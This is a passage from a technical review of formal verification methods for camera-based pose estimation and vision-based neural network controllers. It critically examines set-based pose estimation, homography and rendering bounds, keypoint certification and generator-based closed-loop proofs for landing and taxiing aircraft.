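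In the full problem, a corner's position depends on all six factors, and a pixel restricts a combination of them. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) developed this step in *Out of the Shadows* to find the inputs that could make a network's output unsafe. In their example, the output is 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2 and is unsafe at 3/2 or above, so the unsafe inputs satisfy β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. They form a triangle with one-eighth the area of the original square. The input and output sets are both projections (the "shadows" of the title) of the same cube of factors, so restricting the output also restricts the input.

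For pose estimation, the pixels that could contain a corner replace the unsafe outputs. Each corner adds restrictions, and the true pose must satisfy them all. For example, if the sign can also move up and down, we can separate its height from its distance using the top and bottom corners together, but not using the top corner alone.

The error terms limit how much a corner can trim the box. At the average ratio of 18.6 per cent, even an exact corner position leaves nearly a fifth of the box's width in the direction of the cut. Koller and colleagues repeat the calculation on the trimmed set, where a straight line fits better. Ladner and colleagues trim each box only once, using formulas prepared offline. Repeated trimming might give smaller sets, but it would take more computing time.

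Often several pixels could contain a given corner. The method starts with all lit pixels in the corner's region, called witness pixels. If this region does not overlap any other corner region or polygon, the corner must be on the boundary of the lit area, so the method drops the pixels further inside. In noise-free images, an average of 2.8 to 4.2 witness pixels remain, depending on the resolution. With a noise budget of τ pixels, the τ outermost pixels may all be noise, or one of them may contain the corner. The method therefore keeps these τ pixels and the boundary of the remaining lit area.

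### Why the proof needs no Lipschitz constant

The theorem guarantees that the returned set contains the true pose if that pose lies in the pose region and the image satisfies the noise assumptions. This holds because the marked pixels of the box containing the true pose include every pixel of the target, so the first test keeps the box. Each corner also lies in one of its witness pixels, so no restriction removes the true pose.

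The proof does not need a bound on how much the image changes between neighbouring poses, so it avoids the gap in the trained estimator's error bound, which relies on a Lipschitz constant that binary images do not have. The formulas give the corner positions before rounding, and the method accounts for rounding by allowing each corner to lie anywhere within its witness pixel.

However, the theorem does not limit the size of the set, and returning the entire pose region would satisfy it. A designer therefore cannot guarantee a maximum position error before a flight. The size of the set computed from each image does show how uncertain the pose is, so the aircraft can break off the approach if the set is too large. *Correspondence-Free Camera Pose Estimation by Matching Moments* (2026) also provides a guarantee that depends on the individual result. It uses Lipschitz constants to bound the pose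 error in terms of the mismatch that remains after fitting.

The set can also be empty, which proves that the pose lies outside the region or that the image violates an assumption. The 2023 runway filter always selects a cell, so it provides no such warning. A nonempty set does not prove that the target is in view, since another object could have produced the same pixels.

### The simulated landing

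Ladner and colleagues simulated a camera with 200 by 200 pixels and a focal length of 250 pixels. They drew 100 random poses and used three kinds of runway markings as targets. Every returned set contained the true pose. The calculations ran in MATLAB on a laptop processor.

| | Digits "30" | Letter "R" | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 5,979 | 3,966 | 1,405 |
| Boxes left after the first tests | 41.6 | 28.5 | 30.8 |
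| Offline computing time | 1.86 h | 0.53 h | 0.17 h |
| Time per image, first tests only | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 0.05 s |
| Time per image, full method | 2.81 s | 2.10 s | 2.10 s |
| Share of pose volume after the first tests | 1.29% | 4.28% | 4.82% |
| Share of pose volume at the end | 0.16% | 0.30% | 0.64% |

The figures per image are averages. By these figures, trimming makes the calculation 12 to 42 times slower, although the paper says it barely increases the computing time. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers about 150 to 200 m while the program processes one image. Ladner and colleagues expect a faster programming language and graphics processors to help. Higher resolution adds relatively little time, as going from 100 by 100 to 500 by 500 pixels multiplies the number of pixels by 25 but raises the time per image only from 1.47 to 4.50 seconds.

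The paper describes the pose region as covering the entire landing manoeuvre. But if the units are metres, the distance ranges only from 50 to 350 m, whereas the landing region of Bougacha and colleagues begins 6,000 m before the runway.

### What a share of the volume means in metres

Because the volume is six-dimensional, a share of 0.16 per cent still covers a wide range in each dimension. A box whose sides are a fraction s of each range has a volume of s⁶. A share of 0.16 per cent therefore corresponds to a box with sides 34 per cent of each range, and the 0.64 per cent for the stripes corresponds to 43 per cent. Trimming reduces the volume for the digits by a factor of eight, but it shortens the sides of the equivalent box only from 48 to 34 per cent.

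The landing region is 100 m wide, 200 m high and 300 m deep, with a range of 90° for one angle and 10° for each of the others. For the digits, the equivalent box would measure 34 m by 68 m by 103 m, and its angles would span 31°, 3.4° and 3.4°. A landing system would need a much smaller set, because an aircraft at one side of this box would be 17 m from its middle, which is most of the way from the centreline to the edge of a 45 m wide runway.

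The real sets are probably longer and thinner than this box. The target's position in the image fixes its direction from the camera quite precisely, but its distance affects the image much less. With this camera, a marking 10 pixels to the side of the image centre could be 4 m to the side at a distance of 100 m, or 12 m at 300 m. Ladner and colleagues accordingly describe the position sets as cones.

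The volume does not specify how uncertain each coordinate is. If the method determined the sideways and vertical positions to within 4 per cent of their ranges (4 m and 8 m) but left the distance and all three angles completely unknown, the volume would still be 0.16 per cent. These positions are also those of the target relative to the camera, so the system needs the orientation to find the aircraft's offset from the centreline. At a distance of 300 m, an uncertainty of 10° in heading corresponds to about 50 m of offset. A landing system would therefore need the width of the set in each direction, after conversion to runway coordinates.

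Some sets are much larger than average. For the digits, the standard deviation is 0.41 per cent, more than twice the mean. Since a volume cannot be negative, at least one of the 100 images must have produced a set of 1.2 per cent or more. For the stripes, the same calculation gives at least 5.2 per cent. Most sets must therefore be smaller than the mean, so the conversion above overstates the size of a typical set.

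The paper defines its result as a set of six-dimensional poses, but a caption calls it a "position estimate", so the percentages may refer only to the three position variables. If they do, the sides of the equivalent boxes are 12 to 19 per cent of each range instead of 34 to 43 per cent.

### The sign in front of a real camera

The second experiment uses 138 event-camera images of the slow-vehicle sign, each 640 by 480 pixels. A motion-capture system measured the true poses. The sign's position varies within a 1 m cube, at distances from 0.5 to 1.5 m. Two of the angles span 10° and the third spans 30°.

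The method divides this region into 666 boxes. Their marked images take up 26 MB at one bit per pixel, and the corner regions need additional storage. The drawn images for the sign's grid in the framework of Santa Cruz and colleagues would take up 61 GB, but that grid covers a region with much larger tilts.

The true pose lay in the returned set for all 138 images. On average, the set covered 5.54 per cent of the pose volume for raw images and 1.17 per cent after basic noise removal. In six dimensions, a box covering 1.17 per cent of the volume has sides of 48 per cent of each range, or about 48 cm along each position axis and 5°, 5° and 14° in rotation. For raw images, the sides are 62 per cent of each range. As in the landing, the actual sets may be much narrower across the line of sight and longer along it. A set 11 cm wide and 11 cm high would cover 1.2 per cent of the volume even if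 it spanned the full range of distances and orientations.

Every point in a cube with 48 cm sides is within 41 cm of the centre, which is close to the trained estimator's stated position bound of 434 mm for the same sign. The comparison is rough, because 434 mm is meant to cover the worst pose in a region with much larger tilts, while 41 cm comes from an average volume and an assumed shape. But the set-based result comes from real, noisy images, and its proof lacks the gap described above.

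### Where the assumptions can fail

Ladner and colleagues empirically determined the noise budget for the sign, a maximum of 1 per cent of the image, or 3,072 pixels. If they used the same 138 images to do so, the budget fits those images by construction, and the experiment does not show how often new recordings would exceed it. Even 138 successes on independent images would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2 per cent, and images from one recording provide weaker evidence than independent ones because they resemble one another.

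The budget also has to cover clutter, because the method assumes that the image contains a single object. An object 10 cm across at a distance of 1 m produces a solid patch of about 55 by 55 pixels, which uses nearly the whole budget. But the budget is large compared with the sign, whose outline passes through only about 800 pixels at that distance. If the camera shows just a thin outline, the entire outline could fall outside a box's marked area without exceeding the budget. This may partly explain why the sets for raw images are so much larger.

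The method's most delicate assumption is that noise never switches off an edge pixel. In the example above, suppose the corner's pixel, 100 pixels from the centre, stays dark and the outermost lit pixel is at 99. The method would then place the sign between 952 and 973 mm away, so a single missing pixel would exclude the true pose, at 949 mm. In practice, the error terms and the extra witness pixels that the noise budget requires often leave enough margin to prevent this.

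Event cameras can miss edges even without sensor noise. An edge that moves along its own length hardly changes the brightness of the pixels beneath it, so it produces few events. The corners at its ends should still appear because the adjoining edges point in other directions, but that depends on the camera's sensitivity. Noise removal adds another risk, because the guarantee covers the cleaned images only if the cleaning never deletes a corner's pixel and leaves no more stray pixels than the budget allows. The smaller figure of 1.17 per cent therefore depends on a cleaning step that has not been proven to meet these conditions. Ladner and colleagues suggest using formally verified filters, such as the 2023 runway filter, for this step.

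The whole target also has to be in view. If a corner lies outside the image, its region may contain no lit pixels, and the method as described would discard the correct box. Ladner and colleagues note that bad weather and deliberate changes to the target could also violate the visibility assumption.

### Uncertain measurements and successive images

The method can also account for imprecise knowledge of the camera and the target's shape. A designer can replace the focal length with a range of values, which the calculation carries through to the corner regions. The method transforms three reference points and reconstructs every corner as a weighted sum of them, so a range of weights represents a range of shapes.

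Such allowances make the sets larger. Santa Cruz and colleagues found a 3-pixel mismatch between modelled and real corners. Allowing for that mismatch in each direction would widen the distance range in the example above from 20 mm to 83 mm.

Santa Cruz and colleagues also propose intersecting each set with a prediction from the vehicle's motion, which can shrink the set further. *Set-theoretic Localization for Mobile Robots with Infrastructure-based Sensing* (2021) does this with camera measurements. Suppose an aircraft is between 250 and 350 m from the runway and approaches at 65 to 75 m/s. One second later it must be between 175 and 285 m away. If the set computed from a new image spans 150 to 260 m, the intersection is 175 to 260 m.

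The benefit depends on how the sets overlap. Images from nearly the same direction give cones with nearly the same axis, so their intersection may still be long. Ladner and colleagues point out that a second object at a known distance from the first would give a cone at a different angle and so a smaller intersection. The images of the two objects would have to be separate.

Intersection also makes a wrong set more harmful. If one image violates the noise assumptions and its set excludes the true pose, every later intersection will exclude it too. An empty intersection would reveal the error, but the sets may continue to overlap around a wrong position for some time. A filter based on these sets would need a rule for discarding its history, and the guarantee would have to cover that rule too.

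## Checking existing vision networks against modelled camera motion

Ladner and colleagues avoid a trained network, but most vision systems already contain one, and it usually works on ordinary photographs rather than binary images of a known target. Other work leaves such a network unchanged and uses geometry only to check it. A model of the camera's motion defines the set of images the camera could record, and a verifier checks the network's output over that whole set.

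*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) checks vision networks against modelled camera motion in flat scenes. The method starts from one photograph, computes how each pixel changes as the camera turns or moves, and tries to prove that the network's classification stays correct.

### From one photograph to nearby views

A homography is a mapping between two images that keeps straight lines straight. According to the textbook chapter *Homographies*, it relates two photographs exactly if the scene is flat or if the camera only rotates between them. In a flat scene, a pixel and the plane's position determine the point's depth, so the program needs no other information about the scene's shape.

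Let R and t be the rotation and translation from the first camera's coordinates to the second's, and let the plane consist of all points X with nᵀX + d = 0. The homography is

H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹,

where K is the camera matrix. For the slow-vehicle sign, face-on and 1 m away, n = (0, 0, 1) and d = −1000. If the camera backs away by 50 mm, t = (0, 0, 50), and the matrix in brackets has 1, 1 and 1.05 on its diagonal. Dividing by the third entry shrinks every distance from the image centre by a factor of 1.05, so the sign's height drops from 190 to 181 pixels, as the pinhole equations also give. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the plane disappears from the formula. The results for rotation therefore apply to scenes of any shape.

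For each pixel in the new image, the program applies the inverse homography to find the matching point in the photograph. This point usually lies between four pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of their values. In one of the paper's examples, a yaw movement maps the pixel (34, 47) back to (34.4, 53.5), which gives the four neighbours weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.

This averaging, called bilinear interpolation, avoids the problem that undermined the error bound of Santa Cruz and colleagues. Unlike a binary pixel, an interpolated pixel changes gradually as the camera moves, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant. The division by depth could still cause a jump, but in the experiments this would require a yaw of at least 72°.

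### Bounding a pixel over a range of motion

A network verifier needs simple limits on each pixel's value, so Durand and colleagues enclose that value between straight lines. They adapt a method from *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which developed it for two-dimensional changes such as rotating or scaling the image.

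In one example, a pixel lies at the centre of an image with a focal length of 43 pixels. The photograph is black at that pixel and white from the next column on. As the yaw angle ψ increases from 0°, the pixel's value is 43 tan ψ until it reaches 1 at about 1.33°, and stays there. The method finds an upper limit on this value for yaw angles between 0° and 2° in three steps.

1. Compute the value at a few angles and fit a line above these samples. At 0°, 1° and 2° the values are 0, 0.75 and 1, and the line 0.25 + 0.5ψ lies on or above all three.
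2. Find out how far the pixel can rise above the line between samples. Here the line reaches only 0.92 at 1.33°, where the pixel is already 1. The program cannot see this peak directly, but it knows that the pixel changes by at most 0.75 per degree and the line by 0.5, so the gap between them changes by at most 1.25 per degree. That limits the violation between 1° and 2° to 0.5. Halving the interval repeatedly lowers the limit until it is within a set tolerance of the largest violation found.
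3. Raise the line by that amount, about 0.09 with the tolerance of 0.01 used in the main tests.

A similar calculation gives the lower limit. Durand and colleagues build each limit from two line segments, which follow the curve more closely than one. The verifier VENUS then takes all the pixel limits together and searches for an image within them that changes the classification. The proof uses the Lipschitz constant only to help enclose the pixels. It never multiplies it by a constant for the network, so it avoids the large products that make the trained estimator's bound loose.

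In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected their code, which had left out the slope of the line (0.5 in the example) when computing the Lipschitz constant. A constant that is too small can stop the search early and produce limits that the pixel's value exceeds. The errata do not state whether the correction changes the published percentages.

### What the tests certified

The main tests use networks from the verification competition that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), with 100 images from each data set. The table gives the percentage of images for which VENUS proved that the classification stays correct, and the average running times on a laptop.

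| Motion | Digits | Objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |
| Time to compute the limits | 42 s | 31 min | 4.9 min |
| Time to verify | 8 s | 41 s | 89 min |

Each test varies one motion and holds the other five at zero, and the proof of the Lipschitz bound also covers only one variable. The certified share falls quickly as the range grows. For digits under yaw, it is 76 per cent for a range of 1°, 25 per cent for 5° and zero for 10°. Dividing a wide range into narrow ones would help but would require more queries.

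The application closest to landing is a network that decides whether a runway is visible in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. It classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. Of the images it examined, VENUS certified 16 per cent for movements of up to 10 cm and 1 per cent for rotations of up to 1°. Durand and colleagues called this the first formal verification of a vision-based landing system in their conference abstract, but the network does not estimate a position.

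The tests do not establish that the networks are vulnerable to camera motion, although Durand and colleagues interpret the low percentages as evidence that they are. All the pixels in a real view depend on the same angle, but the verifier, VENUS, lets each pixel take any value between its own limits independently of the others. It searches these limits exhaustively, so it can find a misclassified image that no camera motion produces.

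The tolerance adds to this problem. As printed, the algorithm moves every limit outwards by at least 0.01, even if the camera hardly moves. That is 2.55/255, well within the range of pixel changes that the verification competition uses to test robustness without any motion. For a runway 280 m away, a sideways movement of 10 cm shifts the image by about a hundredth of a pixel at this resolution, assuming a 60° field of view. The runway network was not trained to withstand small pixel changes, so the tolerance alone may cause many of the failures. Repeating the test with zero motion would show how many. Rendering the images that VENUS finds from the actual camera angle would separate real errors from false alarms.

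The translation results are also limited because the printed formulas assume that the camera looks horizontally over a level plane. Only pixels below the horizon can show that plane, but the formulas move the upper pixels too, and the sky shrinks towards the horizon as the camera advances. An upright traffic sign would need different formulas, because moving sideways in front of it shifts its whole image. The paper instead describes sideways motion as a shear, which is how a floor would appear to move.

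### What a photograph keeps and what it leaves out

The homography method starts from a photograph, so it preserves the paint, shading and background that the network normally receives. A polygon model, such as the one Ladner and colleagues use to enclose a target's image over a box of poses, contains only the outline. The homography method can therefore check networks that rely on colour or texture, and for rotations it needs no measurements of the target.

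However, the photograph also fixes the lighting, the weather and the level of detail. Over the LARD 2.0 approach, the image of a runway grows by a factor of 20. Enlarging a photograph from the far end that much would produce a blur, while a real camera at the near end would record the individual stripes. The photograph also contains nothing beyond its edges, so when the camera turns, the program has to fill the gaps with content that a real camera would not record. VENUS certified 34 per cent of the object images with black filling and 42 per cent with a mirror image of the border, both for a yaw range of 2.5°.

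The tests of Durand and colleagues establish local robustness, which suits a classifier because a stop sign remains a stop sign when the camera turns by 2°. A pose estimator has to change its answer as the camera moves. If the pose ξ₀ of the photograph is known, a verifier could instead check that

‖N(x(κ)) − (ξ₀ + κ)‖ ≤ ε

for every motion κ in the range, where x(κ) is the transformed photograph and adding κ stands for applying the motion to the pose. The limits on the pixels are already functions of κ, so the method could supply the necessary input. Durand and colleagues do not test this.

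Even then, the result would cover only poses near one photograph. Covering a landing region would require enough photographs for their ranges to overlap everywhere. With ranges of 10 cm, covering the distances from 6,000 m to 280 m would require 57,200 photographs at a single height, sideways position and orientation. The computing time also grows with the number of pixels. At the rate for the object images, computing the limits for one greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels would take about 52 hours.

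### Scenes with several moving parts

One homography moves the whole image in the same way. Estornell and colleagues divide a scene into objects, give each object its own picture and mask, and describe how each moves as the state of the system changes. In their simulated acrobot, a chain of two linked arms, the first arm rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates about its own joint while also moving with the end of the first.

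Their program puts linear limits on the pixels of each object and mask, then blends the objects into one image. Suppose an arm of brightness 1 covers between 20 and 60 per cent of a pixel, and the background behind it has brightness 0.5. The blended pixel lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If the program bounded the arm's contribution (0.2 to 0.6) and the background's (0.2 to 0.4) separately, their sum would range from 0.4 to 1. Writing both contributions as functions of the same arm angle preserves some of the connection between them and keeps the limits narrower.

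A verifier then propagates the image limits through the controller and uses the equations of motion to compute the set of possible next states. Repeating this produces reachable sets for several time steps. Santa Cruz and Shoukry use the same loop in their closed-loop proof, with a hand-built runway model.

For the acrobot, computing the image limits takes 4.9 seconds at 25 by 25 pixels and 26.2 seconds at 100 by 100, about five times as long for sixteen times as many pixels. The reachable sets become looser with each step, and for the acrobot they loosen fastest at the highest resolution. Each resolution has its own controller, which may explain part of the difference. The method starts from a set of states instead of a photograph, so its guarantee covers a region. But it only works if the scene can be divided into separate pictures, and Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real systems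 would need a further argument connecting the simulation to reality.

### Bounds on images from a reconstructed scene

A single photograph cannot show what becomes visible when the camera moves around an object, so *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses three-dimensional scenes reconstructed from pictures. A scene can be a Gaussian splat, which represents it as many soft, coloured blobs, or a neural radiance field (NeRF), which uses neural networks to give the colour and opacity at any point in space.

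Ji and colleagues replace each step of rendering with linear bounds that hold for a whole range of camera poses. The main difficulty is combining overlapping layers, because the opacity of a front layer affects how much of every layer behind it is visible. Their method rearranges the calculation so that each opacity appears in only one step. In an example with five layers whose opacities may vary by 0.1, the usual formula gives a brightness between 0.780 and 1.029, although no layer is brighter than 1. The rearranged formula gives 0.826 to 0.926, close to the range of 0.831 to 0.922 found in 10,000 random trials. The rearranged formula requires a fixed order of layers, so for blobs whose order changes as the camera turns, the method instead compares the depths of each pair.

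One experiment moves a camera in a full circle around an aeroplane and checks whether a network recognises the aeroplane. The program divides the circle into 62,832 intervals of about 0.006° each, or 4 mm of travel at a distance of 40 m. It certified 74.5 per cent of the intervals in 19 hours. In sampled images, the network was correct throughout 96 per cent of the intervals. The intervals that make up the 21.5-point difference may contain rare errors that the samples missed, or the limits may be too loose to certify them.

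Ji and colleagues also tested pose estimation by comparing the estimate with the true position across a range of camera positions. For a truck in a NeRF scene, with a movement range of 2 m at a distance of 8 m, they certified 70.0 per cent of the intervals in 53 minutes. Sampling found no violation in 75.1 per cent of the intervals. The certificate bounds the pose over a region except in the parts where it fails, and a landing system would need a separate safeguard for those parts.

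The permitted error is 20 per cent of the true value, which is too much for landing. If the percentage refers to distance, it allows an error of 1.6 m for the truck. In another test, with an aeroplane 174 m away, it would allow 35 m. The movement range in that test was only 6 m, so an estimator that always gave the same position would pass. The actual network passed in only 52.4 per cent of the intervals, even under sampling, so either the tolerance is stricter than 35 m or the network is very inaccurate.

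The method handles scenes with up to a million blobs, but the published tests of its pixel limits use images of at most 160 by 160 pixels. The limits loosen quickly as the range of camera motion widens. For a street with trees and a sideways movement of 2 m, the method's upper and lower limits on a pixel's colour were 0.27 apart on average, on a scale where 1.73 means the pixel could have any colour. The average gap in sampled images was 0.06. The guarantee also assumes that the reconstruction matches the real scene.

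### Regions in which the image does not change

An older approach uses the jumps that complicate Lipschitz bounds. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a digital camera records exactly the same image from every position within a small region. A network gives the same output throughout that region, so it can be checked there by running it once, without a network verifier.

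Habeeb and colleagues use scenes made of coloured triangles. Each pixel covers a narrow pyramid of directions from the camera, which they call a pixel torch. The image stays the same as long as the same triangles are in view and each corner stays inside the same pixel's pyramid. The program computes the region of camera positions where this holds, moves it according to the controller's command and divides the result into new regions. It repeats these steps until the vehicle reaches its target or hits something.

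The method covers a region of camera positions exactly, but it has to divide the region into tiny invariant regions. With the event camera used for the slow-vehicle sign, a sideways movement of 1.9 mm at a distance of 1 m shifts every corner by a full pixel, so no invariant region can be wider than 1.9 mm. Covering a square metre of camera positions at this distance would take at least 277,000 invariant regions, and more corners would divide them further. Habeeb and colleagues fix the camera's orientation and report that their basic algorithm works in scenes of about 100 triangles, and they add an abstraction method for more complex scenes. According to Ji and colleagues, later work by Habeeb's group bounds the colour of each pixel over larger regions but still allows only translations.

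### Certifying networks that detect keypoints

Many pose estimators use a network to find known points on an object and then solve the perspective-n-point problem. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) certify this kind of system for aeroplanes parked at an airport, using 23 points on each. Their larger network takes images of 256 by 256 pixels and has about 12 million parameters.

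The set of images consists of all weighted averages of an original photograph and several altered versions. These averages describe a change in brightness exactly, except at pixels that reach pure black or white. They describe an obstruction less well, because averaging a picture with a vehicle and one without gives a transparent vehicle. They do not describe camera motion at all, because the average of two photographs from different positions is a double exposure, not a view from halfway between them. Luo and colleagues leave camera motion to future work.

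For each point, the network produces a heat map whose peak marks the estimated position. The certification then has three steps.

1. Start with a permitted pose error, such as 10° about each axis. Use a linear approximation of the pose solver to calculate how far the points may move in the image.
2. Divide this allowance among the points, so that each has its own permitted rectangle.
3. Group the pixels of each heat map into blocks of that size and ask a verifier whether the correct block always has the highest average. This turns the problem into classification, which existing tools can handle.

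The permitted error is measured from the pose given by the true point positions, so a certificate limits the error as well as the change in the estimate. But it applies only around one photograph, and the argument has two gaps. The linear approximation is accurate only for small errors, and Luo and colleagues test it on random combinations of point errors instead of proving a limit on its inaccuracy. The third step assumes that every heat map is symmetric around its peak, which they support with statistics from several thousand images. The result is therefore weaker than a certified bound on the pose, even for the images it covers.

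Dividing the allowance among the points also rejects harmless errors. Suppose the pose stays acceptable if the horizontal errors of two points sum to between −4 and 4 pixels. Separate limits would have to restrict each error to 2 pixels, so errors of 3 and −3 would fail although they cancel out. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, instead search for a combination of heat maps that violates the joint condition. If none exists, the network is robust for that set of images. Finding one is inconclusive, because the computed set also includes heat maps the network cannot produce. They report that the joint method certifies images under strict error limits where separate checks fail.

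## Learned image generators in place of geometry

A few polygons describe a runway's markings but leave out skid marks, shadows and changes in light. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that complicated scenes often have no exact geometric mapping from the vehicle's state to the image. They therefore trained a network to generate the images, joined it to the controller and verified the two together. A few months earlier, Serrano and colleagues had used a learned generator to check single distance estimates, whereas Katz and colleagues analysed the whole control loop of an aircraft steering itself along a runway.

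### The taxiing problem

The simulated aircraft, a Cessna 208B, taxis at a constant 5 m/s. Its state consists of its distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. A camera on the right wing records the runway, a small network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

If the aircraft is 5 m from the centreline and parallel to it, the rule gives a steering angle of 3.7° towards the centre, which turns the aircraft at about 3.7° per second.

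Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, covering a 200 m stretch of one runway with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course. The originals are colour images of 200 by 360 pixels, according to the 2024 preprint of *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. Katz and colleagues cropped them, converted them to greyscale, reduced them to 8 by 16 pixels and adjusted each to the same average brightness.

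They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two competing networks. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the originals. The generator receives the aircraft's state and two random numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images from the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

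The first generator was a convolutional network with 2.76 million parameters, a type that most verifiers could not handle. Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate it, with four layers of 256 units. They then joined this smaller network to the controller's network, forming a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

### What the proof covered

The range of states was divided into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each 17 cm wide and 0.47° high. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. The equations of motion then determined which cells the aircraft could reach next.

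Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway are those where the aircraft is near the edge and points outwards. Katz and colleagues also proved that if the aircraft starts within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of the right heading, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and never leaves it. This second result has no time limit, whereas Santa Cruz and Shoukry's landing experiment, which used a hand-built runway generator, covered only the next two seconds.

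Both results hold only for images that the generator can produce. The latent variables ranged from −1 to 1 in training, but the proof covers only −0.8 to 0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the training range. This excludes 36 per cent of the latent space.

A generator that produces too few kinds of image makes the proof easier, so a successful proof does not show that any are missing. Katz and colleagues got such a generator when they trained a small network directly against the discriminator. It seemed to produce only images of the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash in the middle.

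They therefore measured how well each generator covers the original images. For each training image, a verifier searched the latent values for the closest image the generator can produce from the same state. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black. Recall is the share of training images whose closest generated image is within a chosen distance, and it was clearly higher for the generator used in the proof than for the faulty one.

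Recall helps in choosing a generator, but it is not part of the guarantee. It could be if the verifier also checked every image within a distance r of a generated one. The proof would then apply to any real image within r of a generated image. Katz and colleagues mention combining the generator with noise in this way as future work.

Such a proof might fail. On images the generator had not seen, Akinwande and colleagues measured a root-mean-square error of 0.041 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is about 10/255, slightly more than the largest change in the verification competition's image problems. Earlier work on taxiing also found sequences of small image disturbances that steer the aircraft off the runway.

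### Smaller reachable sets

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) kept the generator and reduced two sources of excess in the reachable sets.

The method of Katz and colleagues treats state and steering separately, which is one reason its ranges are wider than necessary. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline with a heading error θ between 0° and 1°, and the network estimates both position and heading correctly. The steering angle is −0.44θ, so after a second the heading error is about 0.56θ, or between 0° and 0.56°. The method instead gives a range from −0.44° to 1°, because it adds the smallest heading error (0°) to the smallest steering angle (−0.44°) and the largest heading error (1°) to the largest steering angle (0°), although these pairs never occur together. Cai and colleagues analyse the network and the equations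 of motion together, which preserves the connection between heading and steering.

The other source is rounding. After each step, the earlier method replaces the reachable set with all the cells the set touches. Cai and colleagues join two or three steps into one larger network and round only after the last of them.

For the taxiing aircraft, the final region near the centreline covers 661 cells with the earlier method. Preserving the connection reduces this to 383 cells, and joining two steps reduces it to 240. According to the preprint, moving from single to double steps increases the total computing time across all machines from 51 to 3,955 hours.

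Rounding does more harm in their other test, in which a car must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and the cells are 0.6 m long. A car 60 m away that moves at no more than 0.3 m/s covers at most 15 mm per step, but part of the set crosses into the next cell, and rounding adds that whole cell. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the computed set has reached the obstacle. Single steps proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Double steps proved 384 safe, and triple steps proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 undecided. Slowing the controller to ten actions a second cut the undecided share from 39 to 7.4 per cent, though it also made slightly more cells unsafe.

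The braking proof covers very little of the variation that the generator learned. The generator's four latent variables follow a standard normal distribution in training, but the proof limits each to between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw falls within all four limits about four times in a billion. For each distance, the proof therefore covers only images close to a single typical one, rather than a range of realistic conditions.

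Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. They compare generated and original images by showing pairs side by side, and their proof includes no measure of the difference.

### Adding the gap to the guarantee

In *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller* (2025), Geng, Zhou and colleagues remove the latent variables, so their generator draws exactly one 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image for each state. They argue that nobody can choose sensible limits for a latent variable that has no physical meaning, and that wide limits produce image sets far larger than the real set.

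A single image cannot be right in every situation, so the generator learns both to match the original image's pixels and to produce an image that leads the controller to issue the same command. The second objective matters because a slightly misplaced object can change the command a great deal while hardly affecting the average pixel error.

Geng and colleagues measure the remaining gap by its effect on the vehicle's path. They run the original system and the one with generated images from the same starting state and record the largest difference between the two paths. They then use conformal prediction to compute a bound on this difference that holds with at least 95 per cent probability for a new starting state from the same distribution. Widening the reachable set by this bound ensures that it contains the original system's state with at least the same probability.

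The tests use three simple control tasks and a braking car. The table gives the bounds and the share of successful cells that the method recognises before and after widening. A cell counts as successful if all 100 simulated runs from it reach the goal.

| | Pole on a cart | Car on a hill | Pendulum | Braking car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% bound with a GAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 | 0.012 |
| 95% bound without latent variables | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.007 |
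| Successful cells recognised before widening | 85% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Successful cells recognised after widening | 13% | 94% | 65% | 97% |

The goal is for the pole to be within 12° (0.209 radians) of upright. Widening the reachable set by 0.093 on each side uses up 5.3° of the 12°, so few cells still pass. None could pass with the GAN's bound of 1.472. Part of this loss is avoidable, because the bound adds the differences in position, speed and angle and applies the total to each. A separate bound for the angle could be much smaller.

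The 95 per cent guarantee applies to a starting state drawn at random from the whole region, so it does not necessarily hold within a single cell marked as successful. The pole's region has 3,600 cells. If the starting states are evenly spread, the bound could fail for every start in 180 of them and still meet its guarantee.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

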